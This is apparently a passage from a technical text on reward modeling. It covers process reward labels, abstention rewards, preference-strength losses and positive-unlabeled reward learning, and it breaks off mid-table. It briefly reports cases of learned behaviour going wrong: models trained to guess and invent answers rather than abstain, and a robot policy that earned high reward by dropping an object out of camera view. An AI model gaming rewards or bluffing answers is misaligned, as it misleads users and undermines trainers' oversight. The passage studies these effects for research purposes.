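Lightman and colleagues trained their reward model to predict the probability of each of the three labels, so neutral was a separate category during training and had no number. They chose whether to count neutral as good or bad only when they computed a score. If step 2 has a 25% probability of being positive and a 70% probability of being neutral, its score is 0.95 when neutral counts as good and 0.25 when it counts as bad. They then combined the step scores into one score for the solution, either by multiplying them or by taking the lowest. The table shows how often each version picked a right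 answer from 1,860 solutions to a problem.

| | Product of step scores | Lowest step score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as good | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as bad | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The test had 500 problems, so the largest gap amounts to four problems. Neutral steps made little difference to best-of-N sampling, but they could matter more when a policy learns from the scores. Early in the project, labelers built solutions step by step and could continue from a neutral step if no positive one was available. They often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made very slow progress. Rewarding neutral steps as much as positive ones would do little to train a policy out of such runs.

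*VersaPRM* (2025) uses a similar scale of GOOD, OK and BAD, where OK covers correct steps that are redundant or make only partial progress. A step that takes extensive effort to verify is BAD even if it is true.

### Stopping at the first error

PRM800K labels end at the first negative step, so step 4 above would have no label. Lightman and colleagues stopped there partly to compare step labels fairly with outcome labels. Both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution, and for an incorrect one the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. Stopping there also limits the labelers' work, because without an answer key they have to look for the first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is right.

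The stopping rule also determines what a step's score estimates. If every labeled step follows only correct steps, the score estimates the probability that this step is correct given that the earlier ones are. By the chain rule of probability,

P(all steps correct) = P(step 1 correct) × P(step 2 correct, given step 1 correct) × …

so multiplying the scores gives the probability that the whole solution is correct. (In practice, this favors short solutions a little. Ten steps at 0.97 each give 0.74, and twenty give 0.54.)

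*AutoPRM* (2024) instead labels every step after the first significant error as incorrect. Step 4 then gets a 0 even though its addition is right, and a step's score estimates the probability that no significant error has occurred so far. The last step's score already covers the whole solution, so multiplying the scores would count an early mistake several times. VersaPRM's criteria allow a GOOD step to correct an earlier mistake, which requires labeling each step after an error by its own quality.

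Labelers also have to agree on what an error is. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels steps by translating them into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and marks the first step that is not justified. ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first error in a solution, counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid. In later stages of training, the number of times the LeanPRM verifier flagged an error before ProcessBench's first one rose from 158 to 379. *LeanPRM* attributes most of the verifier's lower performance on this benchmark to the difference in conventions, but does not test this directly. The translation can also create false negatives. In one example, a mathematically sound step got the label "incorrect" because its Lean version named a theorem in a form the software didn't accept.

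To measure what step labels add, Lightman and colleagues labeled the same solutions in three ways: by step, using their large reward model in place of people; by outcome, using the same model; and by outcome, using an answer key. Smaller reward models trained on the step labels picked right answers more often than those trained on either set of outcome labels, at every dataset size. The large model's outcome labels also worked better than the answer key's, probably because the model rejected solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

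### Estimating step labels by finishing the solution

Human step labels are expensive, so developers often estimate them. In Monte Carlo estimation, a language model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and a checker compares each final answer with the answer key. The step's soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

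In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), Alibaba's Qwen team tried both hard and soft labels. The team took about 500,000 problems, generated six to eight solutions to each, and then generated eight completions from each step of every solution. They removed all steps after one labelled 0, and trained with cross-entropy on the hard labels and squared error on the soft ones.

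Both labels measure the chance of success from a given step, not whether the step is correct. If each completion succeeds with probability q, a step gets the hard label 0 when all eight completions fail, which has probability (1 − q)⁸. A correct step in a very hard problem, with q = 0.1, gets a 0 in 43% of cases. A wrong step in an easier problem, where 30% of completions still succeed, gets a 0 in only 6%. Soft labels also rank the wrong step higher, with an average of 0.3 compared with 0.1 for the correct step.

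The team compared these labels with those from a language model judge and with the human labels in PRM800K. The best-of-8 column shows average accuracy on seven mathematics tests. The ProcessBench score combines the share of errors located with the share of correct solutions accepted. The last two columns give these shares for its olympiad-level problems.

| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Best of 8 | ProcessBench | Errors located | Correct solutions accepted |
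|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, older Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 7.4% | 93.8% |
| Completions, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| Language-model judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 35.7% | 87.3% |

The human labels gave by far the best error detection with the least data. The model trained on the Qwen team's completions accepted 91.2% of correct solutions to grade-school problems but only 41.3% of those to olympiad problems. This drop would be expected if correct steps in hard problems often got a 0. In contrast, the model trained on the Math-Shepherd data accepted nearly everything. The bias therefore also depends on which problems and which completing model a developer uses.

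The best-of-8 results are close together, and none beats majority vote, which scored 66.2. Best-of-8 counts only final answers, so rejecting a right answer with faulty reasoning doesn't raise a reward model's score. Zhang and colleagues found that such solutions are common, especially for harder problems, and argue that best-of-N alone is a misleading test of a process reward model.

They also tested how many completions should succeed before a step counts as correct. Results got worse as they raised the cut-off from 1/8 to 7/8, and the best rule was to label a step 0 only if all eight completions failed. A strict cut-off can hurt because it labels more correct steps 0. If each completion from a correct step succeeds 40% of the time, the step gets a 0 in under 2% of cases when one success is enough, but in 83% when more than half must succeed.

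A developer can avoid an absolute cut-off by comparing each step with the one before it. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which studies a model that writes tests for computer programs, labels each step by its success rate relative to the previous step's. It uses a cut-off of 0.5 for the first step and whenever the previous step's rate is zero. People who checked 450 step labels in a separate evaluation set corrected 46 of them.

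Zhang and colleagues got a larger improvement from filtering. They kept a solution only if the completion labels and the language-model judge's labels put its first error in the same place. About 40% of the 860,000 examples passed. A reward model trained on these was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the completion labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels.

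Hard and soft labels performed about equally well when models were trained on 3 million unfiltered examples, but hard labels also did much better on both tests when training used only the 1.5 million that passed the filter. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise had hidden the difference. Once most of the mistakes are gone, a hard label gives nearly every correct step a 1, while a soft label still gives some of them 3/8 because the problem is difficult. Eight completions also give only a rough estimate of a probability.

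The final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on filtered hard labels, scored 67.6 on best-of-8 and 73.5 on ProcessBench. With completion labels, the last step's score worked best for scoring a whole solution, while the product or minimum of the step scores worked better with labels from people or the judge. This fits the earlier calculation, since a success rate at the last step already reflects the steps before it and multiplying the rates makes no sense.

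### Labels that measure progress

A progress label is the success rate after a step minus the rate before it. Zero means the step did not change the chance of success, and a negative label means the step reduced it. Suppose the policy has an 80% chance of solving 17 × 24 at the start, and 90%, 90%, 20% and 10% after the four steps above. The labels are then +0.1, 0, −0.7 and −0.1, with the 0 going to the filler in step 2.

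If q₀ is the success rate at the start and qₙ the rate after the last step, the labels add up to

(q₁ − q₀) + (q₂ − q₁) + … + (qₙ − qₙ₋₁) = qₙ − q₀

so a solution can't raise its total by adding filler. The drawback is noise. With eight completions and a true success rate of one half, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.18, and the difference between two of them has one of 0.25. Small steps forward are lost in this.

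Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, avoid the repeated completions by reading a language model's probabilities directly. They ask how much a step raises the log-probability of the right answer, and subtract the average rise for four plausible wrong answers:

label = rise for the right answer − average rise for the wrong answers

If the step "17 × 4 = 58" lowers the log-probability of the correct answer, 408, by 1.5 and raises that of the wrong answers by 0.5 on average, its label is −1.5 − 0.5 = −2. In practice, most labels fall between −3 and 3.

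Cross-entropy needs a target between 0 and 1, so the researchers subtract the median label from each label, divide by the typical distance from the median, and apply σ to the result, z, to get the target. The loss is lowest when the reward model's score equals z. Scores can therefore still be negative, but a score of zero now means that a step is as helpful as the median step. If the median step helps a little, a step that changes nothing scores below zero.

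They compared this with plain completion labels and process advantage verifiers (PAV), a 2024 method that adds a progress term to the success rate. All three used the same 80,000 solutions.

| Label | PRMBench | AUC | Labeling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of completions | 38.8 | 0.759 | 1.00 |
| Success rate plus progress (PAV) | 49.6 | 0.757 | 1.17 |
| Change in answer probabilities | 58.8 | 0.765 | 0.16 |

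Measuring progress greatly improved results on PRMBench, a benchmark for judging individual steps, but hardly changed the AUC. The new labels were noisy for early steps, when the labeling model is still far from an answer. Using completions for the first step raised the PRMBench score to 60.7 but roughly doubled the labeling time. Another weakness is that simply stating the right answer in a step would raise its probability at least as much as deriving it.

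### When guessing pays

The correctness labels for 17 × 24 give both response B ("398") and response C ("I am not sure") a 0, so they don't train a reward model to score C above B. Training a policy on the same labels favors guesses like B over abstentions, because only a guess can be right.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention a, and a wrong answer w, and let p be the probability that an answer is right. Answering earns p + (1 − p)w on average, which is more than a when

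p > (a − w) / (1 − w)

Guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's confidence exceeds the abstention label's position on the scale from "wrong" (0%) to "right" (100%). The model therefore needs more than 50% confidence if the label is halfway along the scale, and more than 75% if it is three-quarters of the way.

| Right | Abstain | Wrong | Guessing pays when p is above |
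|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −t / (1 − t) | t |
| 1 − t | 0 | −t | t |
| 1 | t | 0 | t |

The second row shows that a negative label for wrong answers discourages guessing only if it is lower than the label for abstaining. The last three rows are the same rule on different scales. Multiplying the fourth row by 1 − t gives the fifth, and adding t to that gives the sixth. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the fifth row, where a threshold of 0.85 gives a right answer 0.15 and a wrong answer −0.85.

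A reward model can learn this rule under any of the three losses. With squared error, its best score for a response is the average label, so it ranks an answer above "I am not sure" exactly when p exceeds the threshold. With cross-entropy, the developer can give abstentions the target t. An abstention then scores log(t / (1 − t)) and an answer scores log(p / (1 − p)), so the answer ranks higher if p > t.

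If the training pairs rank right answers above abstentions and abstentions above wrong answers, minimizing the pairwise loss makes the difference between an answer's score and an abstention's score log(p / (1 − p)). Here p is the share of right answers among responses the reward model can't distinguish, which can differ from the policy's own confidence. The answer scores higher when p is above 50%. To move this threshold to t, the developer has to weight each pair that contains a wrong answer by t / (1 − t).

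### Why binary grading encourages invented answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers teach models to guess by giving "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Some invented answers come from pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead. But if right answers earn 1 and everything else earns 0, abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the model is.

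They illustrate this with two models that know the same facts, one that abstains when unsure and one that guesses. The guesser scores higher on any test that counts only right answers, so a developer who selects models by such tests will select for guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit.

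The mathematics is correct, but the argument also depends on the assumption that benchmark scores strongly influence how developers train models. That assumption is unnecessary when an answer checker supplies the reward directly, because the policy then gets more reward for guessing than for abstaining.

They propose stating the penalty in the question, by telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident because a mistake loses t / (1 − t) points. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) One model can then do well at every level of caution, whereas with an unstated penalty a developer has to choose between a bold model and a cautious one.

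### Training with three rewards

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how giving abstentions their own reward value affects a policy. They trained two language models by reinforcement learning on factual questions. One version of the reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, while the other gave 0 for an abstention. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with access to retrieved documents. CRAG is one of the four question sets.

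| Questions | Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| CRAG | Two rewards | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| CRAG | Three rewards | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| Average of four sets | None | 37.7% | 8.2% | 54.1% |
| Average of four sets | Two rewards | 52.2% | 0.1% | 47.7% |
| Average of four sets | Three rewards | 44.4% | 36.8% | 18.8% |

With two rewards, the model almost stopped abstaining, as the guessing rule predicts. With three, its share of right answers was 7.8 points lower on average, and its share of wrong answers was 28.9 points lower. If the two policies differ only in which questions they answer, the model trained with three rewards would have been right on about 21% of the questions it declined, well below the 50% needed for guessing to earn more reward than abstaining. An evaluation that measures only accuracy would still favor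 the policy that guesses, even though it makes two and a half times as many mistakes.

Wei and colleagues' measure, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, uses the same weights as the three rewards, so it favors the policy trained on them. The separate rates are more informative. They show that a model with little knowledge gives far fewer right answers after training with three rewards. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B answered 28.6% of questions correctly after training with two rewards but only 18.6% with three, while its wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 12.9%.

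The method compares each response with others to the same question. If one response is wrong and another abstains, a reward with only two values scores them the same and the policy learns nothing from the pair, whereas a reward with three values scores the abstention higher. *KARL* (2026) finds that groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions have the most influence on how a policy learns to abstain, and argues that fixed rewards make poor use of them. Wei and colleagues also describe a variant in which an abstention earns +1 instead of 0 if none of 256 sampled answers to the question is right.

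Stating a threshold in the prompt is a weaker tool, at least for small models. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased the rate further, but it lowered it by less than one percentage point. Moon also reports that four leading models did abstain more as the threshold rose in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the 2026 version of the work by Kalai and colleagues. However, at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

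Moon then trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer or abstain according to the stated threshold, using examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Training at four thresholds mostly corrected this. But asking for a reply of a few words still made the model answer 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, so it had partly learned to react to the wording of the prompt.

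### Degrees of preference

Pairs can have grades too. Wang and colleagues encoded their annotators' grades of preference as a strength m, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". Let d be the gap r_chosen − r_rejected. They compared the plain pairwise loss with two that use the strength:

margin loss = −log σ(d − m)

scaled loss = −m log σ(d)

With the margin loss, a stronger preference needs a larger gap between the scores to reach the same loss. Suppose judges disagree about a pair, and training includes the votes on both sides, all with the same strength. The scaled loss is then minimized at the same gap as the plain loss, because it only counts each vote m times, while the margin loss is generally minimized at a different gap. If all the judges agree, no finite gap minimizes any of the three losses. The table shows how strongly each loss still pushes the scores apart at a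 gap of 2.

| Strength of preference | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better (1) | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Better (2) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Much better (3) | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 |

The margin loss treats the numbers 1, 2 and 3 as distances on the reward model's scale. The choice of 3 for "much better" is arbitrary, and a developer who encoded the strengths as 10, 20 and 30 would train the model to produce much larger gaps between rewards. The scaled loss uses the numbers only as relative weights, so multiplying them all by ten would be the same as raising the learning rate.

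The scaled loss is the weighting that raised the RewardBench score in the earlier comparison with regression. The margin loss left the overall score unchanged:

| Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

Adding the margin raised the safety score by four points and lowered the reasoning score by three. When Wang and colleagues started from the model trained on helpfulness grades, the margin loss (93.0) slightly outscored the plain one (92.7), but the scaled loss stayed ahead of both. The scaled loss probably leads partly because strong preferences are more reliable. When annotators called one response much better, its separate helpfulness grade was usually three or four points higher. Giving such pairs more weight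 reduces the influence of close calls, which annotators are more likely to get wrong.

### Predicting a rating instead of a score

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has the reward model spread its probability over a fixed list of ratings. The ratings are ordinal, meaning that they have an order but no assumed distance between them. The probability that the chosen response gets the higher rating is

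P(chosen > rejected) = Σ over ratings s of P(chosen gets s) × P(rejected gets less than s)

and the loss is minus the logarithm of this. Suppose there are three ratings, the chosen response has probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 from lowest to highest, and the rejected one has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then the result is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.63. A wide spread can show that the model is unsure, and two separate peaks can represent annotators who disagree, neither of which a single score can do.

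Pairs alone don't determine which rating a response deserves. On a ten-point scale, ratings of 2 and 1 fit a pair as well as 9 and 8. The paper therefore labels some of the responses good, normal or bad and trains the model to place its probability in the matching part of the scale. "Normal" has its own range, so a decent response can lose a comparison without counting as bad. Responses without these labels can still contribute through their pairs.

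The quality labels changed the results only slightly. Across four model sizes, they raised the average on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points and lowered the RewardBench score by 0.2 to 2.4 points. The paper leaves RewardBench out of its preferred average because some of its test data may have leaked into training sets. The best version, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 68.9, compared with 64.3 for a 27-billion-parameter model trained with the pairwise loss. The two started from different language models, so the ordinal method may not explain the whole difference. The main purpose of the quality labels is to make a rating mean the same thing from one prompt to the next, and benchmarks that compare responses to the same prompt can't test that.

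## Treating missing feedback as a zero

Nobody judges most of what a language model or a robot does. A developer typically has a small set of demonstrations (examples of good behavior from people or expert systems) and a large pool of unjudged behavior. Developers commonly label every demonstration 1 and everything in the pool 0. The 0 means "not a demonstration", but training treats it as "bad". Any good behavior in the pool is then a false negative, like a correct answer that a faulty checker rejects.

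### What the reward model learns

Take equal numbers of demonstrations and pool responses, and suppose that 40% of the pool is as good as the demonstrations and looks no different. For every 100 demonstrations labeled 1, there are 40 equivalent responses labeled 0. The best prediction for a good response is its average label:

100 / (100 + 40) = 1 / 1.4 = 0.71

With correct labels, the best prediction for a good response would be 1. Bad responses occur only in the unlabeled pool, so their best prediction is 0, and the reward model still ranks good responses above bad ones.

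This ranking is safe only if the demonstrations cover every kind of good response. If all the demonstrators answer "What is 17 × 24?" by writing out the partial products, a bare "408" appears only in the pool, so its average label is 0, the same as for the wrong answer "398".

The wrong labels also make it useful for the network to detect where a response came from. Let g be the share of good responses in the pool. The best prediction for a good response is 1 / (1 + g), and a network that judges only quality has an average cross-entropy of at least

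½ [log(1 + g) + g log((1 + g) / g)]

A network can get its loss below this only by using incidental differences between the demonstrations and the pool, such as the lighting in a robot's camera images. If such a difference perfectly separates the two, the loss can fall to zero.

| Share of the pool that is good | Best prediction for a good response | Loss that only incidental differences can remove |
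|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Once the whole pool is good, the best prediction is 0.5 for everything, and only incidental differences are left to learn.

This happens in practice when the pool is the policy's own behavior. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016) trains a classifier to tell an expert's behavior from the policy's, which is labeled zero. It uses the classifier's output as the reward and keeps retraining the classifier as the policy improves. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, point out that the zeros are mostly correct at the start, when the policy fails at nearly everything, but that later the policy often succeeds and still gets zeros. The classifier then picks up irrelevant features, and the policy can get a low reward whatever it does.

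### Estimating the loss on failures

Positive-unlabeled learning treats the unlabeled pool as a mixture of good and bad responses. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) applies it to reward models for robots.

Let R be the predicted probability that a response is good, and let η be the share of successes that the developer assumes. With labeled failures, the developer could minimize

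η × (average of −log R over successes) + (1 − η) × (average of −log(1 − R) over failures)

There are no labeled failures, but the average of any quantity over the pool is

pool average = η × (average over successes) + (1 − η) × (average over failures)

Applying this to −log(1 − R) and rearranging gives the missing term:

(1 − η) × (average over failures) = pool average − η × (average over successes)

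The demonstrations can stand in for the successes. Writing D[…] for an average over the demonstrations and P[…] for one over the pool, the loss becomes

loss = η D[−log R] + P[−log(1 − R)] − η D[−log(1 − R)]

The last term cancels the zeros that the pool's good responses received. In the example, these responses contribute the label 0 with weight 0.4. If η is also 0.4, the last term removes that contribution, so only the label 1 remains and the best prediction is 1 again.

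### When the assumed share is wrong

Suppose the true share is g but the developer assumes η. Good responses now have the label 1 with weight η and the label 0 with weight g − η. If η is too low, their best prediction is

η / (η + g − η) = η / g

Assuming 0.2 when the truth is 0.4 gives a good response 0.5, and the prediction falls toward 0 as η does.

If η is too high, the weight on the label 0 becomes negative. The loss then keeps falling without limit as R approaches 1 on good responses. Even with the right η, a large network can cause the same problem by memorizing the demonstrations. The estimated loss on failures then goes below zero, which is impossible for a real cross-entropy. Xu and Denil therefore use a non-negative version of the method, which takes a corrective training step whenever the estimate falls too far.

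With this correction, a high η makes bad responses look good. Let the true share be 0.4, the assumed share 0.7, and the prediction for good responses 0.99, so that −log(1 − R) is 4.6. If L is the same quantity for bad responses, the estimate is zero when

0.4 × 4.6 + 0.6 × L = 0.7 × 4.6

which gives L = 2.3 and a prediction of 0.9 for bad responses.

Xu and Denil observed both errors when a simulated robot arm learned to lift an object. The classifier labeled everything a failure when the assumed share of successes was low, and everything a success when it was high. A share of 0.5 gave the best classifier and the best policy. They chose this value by trial and kept it fixed, although the true share rises as the policy improves.

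### What the correction gained

Xu and Denil compared the corrected classifier with GAIL on three simulated tasks. Every version made a two-legged figure walk nearly as well as the expert. In the lifting task, the original GAIL failed from the beginning. GAIL learned once the researchers distorted the training images to discourage memorization, but the corrected version learned faster and came close to the expert. In the harder task of stacking two cubes, GAIL's classifier began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The corrected version did much better but still fell short of the expert.

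On the lifting task, GAIL's classifier kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but increasingly rejected ones it had never seen. The corrected classifier accepted both, and over time it accepted more of the policy's behavior, until the accepted share roughly matched the assumed share, η = 0.5. Xu and Denil count this match as a success, but the correction pushes the accepted share toward η, so the match may be weak evidence of how often the policy succeeded.

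They also used the method to decide when to trust an ordinary reward model. They treated the states with human-style reward labels as positives and the policy's own states as unlabeled, and set the reward to zero wherever the classifier rated a state as too unfamiliar. Without this check, one policy dropped the object while its gripper was out of the camera's view and still got a high reward. When the check was added, the reward fell as soon as the gripper left the view. Here a zero means that the reward model is unreliable, so a policy can also lose reward for a good but unfamiliar solution.

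Żołna and colleagues used a fixed dataset, with no further practice. Each of their four robot-arm tasks had 8,000 recorded attempts, about a quarter of them successful. They used 161 to 298 successful attempts per task as demonstrations and put the rest in the pool. They trained a reward model, used it to score all the data, and trained a policy on the result. The table shows two of the tasks. The score is the number of steps, out of 400, during which the task was in its solved state.

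| Training | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
| Imitate all the data | 103 | 210 |
| Reward 1 for demonstrations and 0 for the pool | 58 | 208 |
| Reward model trained on those labels | 173 | 232 |
| Reward model with the correction | 214 | 257 |
| True rewards | 312 | 300 |

Even the uncorrected reward model did much better than using its training labels directly as rewards. A network that can't memorize every image gives similar images similar scores, so a success in the pool scores somewhat higher because it resembles the demonstrations. To encourage this, Żołna and colleagues distorted the images and trained the reward model on only half of the pool. The correction then added 41 points on one task and 25 on the other.

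They set η to 0.5 throughout, about twice the share of successful attempts in the pool. Their version lacks the non-negative step, so setting η too high pushes good responses up without also pushing bad ones up. This may be why the error did so little harm.

### Why plain zeros sometimes work

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) uses the uncorrected labels as rewards, without training a reward model. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each step in the expert's demonstrations and 0 for each step it takes itself. It learns by Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action.

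The zeros become less accurate as the agent starts to act like the expert. To limit the damage, half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations. If λ is the weight on the agent's own steps, expert-like behavior keeps an average reward of at least

1 / (1 + λ)

which is 0.5 at the default λ = 1, the same value as for a reward model whose whole pool is good. Unlike a good response in an all-good pool, expert-like behavior still competes with other actions that earn 0. Reddy and colleagues also recommend stopping when the loss has converged.

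Their method depends on practice in the environment. Because Q-learning counts later rewards, an action that leads back to a demonstrated situation gains value even though its own reward is 0. In a racing game, the researchers started the car at a right angle to the track, a position absent from the demonstrations. Their agent scored 375, compared with 480 for the expert, −45 for plain imitation and −97 for GAIL. In a spacecraft landing game, it succeeded 89% of the time from an unfamiliar position. This fell to 12% when it trained on the demonstrations alone and to 41% when its training ignored later rewards.

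Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) show in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* when zeros can work. They add a large unlabeled dataset to a small one with true rewards, and give each unlabeled step the lowest reward possible in the task, rescaled to 0. If a fraction f of an action's records have a true reward r and the rest get 0, the action's average reward is f × r. When f is the same for every action, all the average rewards shrink by the same factor and the best policy stays the same. But if f varies, an action can look bad because few of its records have labels.

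More data also reduces sampling error, which comes from seeing each situation only a few times. In the paper's analysis, sampling error grows with the square of the task's length, while the bias from the zeros grows in proportion to the length. Zeros are therefore most promising for long tasks with little labeled data and plenty of unlabeled data. This advantage doesn't apply to a chatbot response that gets one score for the whole text.

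The idea was tested on a simulated one-legged robot, with 10,000 labeled steps and about a million unlabeled ones. "Expert", "medium" and "random" describe the policy that produced the data.

| Labeled data | Unlabeled data | Labeled data only | Zeros for unlabeled data | Zeros, selected data | True rewards for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
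| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Adding unlabeled data with zero rewards hurt performance in two cases, for different reasons. With expert and medium data, true rewards gave the same poor result, so the problem was the extra data. Yu and colleagues attribute this case to incorrect rewards, but their own comparison contradicts that. With medium and random data, true rewards gave 38.9 and zeros only 9.9, so the zeros caused the poor result. Using only the unlabeled steps that the learning algorithm already valued highly fixed both cases.

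The result in the last row is the most surprising, because all the expert behavior there has a reward of zero. Methods that learn from fixed data usually penalize behavior that departs from that data, so adding expert behavior helps whatever its label. A reward model learns only from the labels, so no such penalty offsets the effect of a wrong one.

Yu and colleagues' results in a simulated maze suggest that a value that works as a reward may not work as a training label. With 10,000 expert steps and a large unlabeled set, using zeros directly as rewards for the unlabeled data scored 82.7, up from 17.2 without that data. Two methods that trained a classifier with the unlabeled data as negatives scored 0.0, as did an ordinary reward predictor. Yu and colleagues suggest that predictors generalize badly from so few labels and that policies exploit any rewards they overestimate. A zero can't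 overestimate a reward if zero is the minimum. Żołna and colleagues found instead that learned rewards did better. Żołna and colleagues' precautions against memorization may explain part of the difference, but the two teams also used different learning algorithms.

### When a trainer says nothing

People who train an agent by hand also leave many actions without feedback. Dog trainers, for example, often reward good behavior with treats and ignore the rest, so no treat means "wrong". If a trainer only scolds, the dog has to infer that silence means "right". In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) studied how people use feedback and silence to train a virtual dog to chase rats away from a field.

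| How people gave feedback | Training sessions |
|---|---|
| Usually responded to both right and wrong actions | 93 |
| Usually rewarded right actions and ignored wrong ones | 125 |
| Usually punished wrong actions and ignored right ones | 6 |
| Rarely responded to either | 3 |

Silence therefore meant disapproval in over half of the sessions and approval in very few. Their journal article, *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015), models this with three probabilities. A trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action that seems right, and stays silent with probability μ₋ after one that seems wrong. Then

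P(silence, given a right action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence, given a wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

If ε = 0.1 and a trainer mostly gives rewards, with μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9, silence follows 18% of right actions and 82% of wrong ones, so it is 4.6 times as likely after a wrong action. Swapping μ₊ and μ₋ makes silence equally strong evidence that the action was right. If they are equal, silence carries no information.

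A fixed label of 0 can't represent this, because with +1 for a reward and −1 for a punishment, it puts silence halfway between them for every trainer. If estimates start at 0, a wrong action that a trainer has ignored ten times also has the same estimate as one the agent has never tried.

In their first study, Loftin and colleagues compared three ways for a virtual dog to learn from a trainer's feedback. Two averaged numerical rewards, and the third treated each response as evidence about which action was right. The dog learned the whole task in 19% of sessions when averaging counted silence as zero, 17% when averaging ignored silence, and 53% with the evidence-based method. That gain can't come from interpreting silence, because the method assumed trainers were equally likely to stay silent after right and wrong actions (μ₊ = μ₋ = 0.1). A second study, mostly with dog trainers, tested an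 agent that also inferred each trainer's habits from situations where it already knew the right action. It learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the agent with the fixed assumption. These studies were small (only 26 people in the second one finished training at least one dog), and the task had only twelve situations and four actions.

### Users who don't react

Like trainers who rarely give feedback, users of language models often don't respond to output they like. Someone may copy a useful fact into a document but is unlikely to copy a good joke. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) model the probability that a user copies a response as the probability that the user likes it multiplied by the probability that the user acts on that preference.

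Suppose 50% of users like a factual answer and 60% of those copy it, while 90% like a chatty answer and 5% of those copy it. The factual answer is then copied 30% of the time and the chatty one 4.5%, so a reward model trained with every missing copy labeled 0 scores the factual answer higher, even though fewer people like it. The heart emojis in Han and colleagues' data have the same weakness.

Standard positive-unlabeled learning doesn't solve this problem, because it usually assumes that satisfied users are equally likely to react to any response. Wang, Yang and colleagues instead train one network to estimate q, the probability that a user likes the response, and another to estimate a, the probability that the user is inclined to act. If there was no copy, the probability that the user still liked the response is

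q(1 − a) / (1 − qa)

The method replaces the training targets of 0 with 0.29 for the factual answer and 0.90 for the chatty one, and updates these values as the two networks learn.

The researchers simulated users from three datasets with known labels. They measured R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model's predictions explain.

| How the method treats a missing copy | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
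|---|---|---|---|
| As a negative | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
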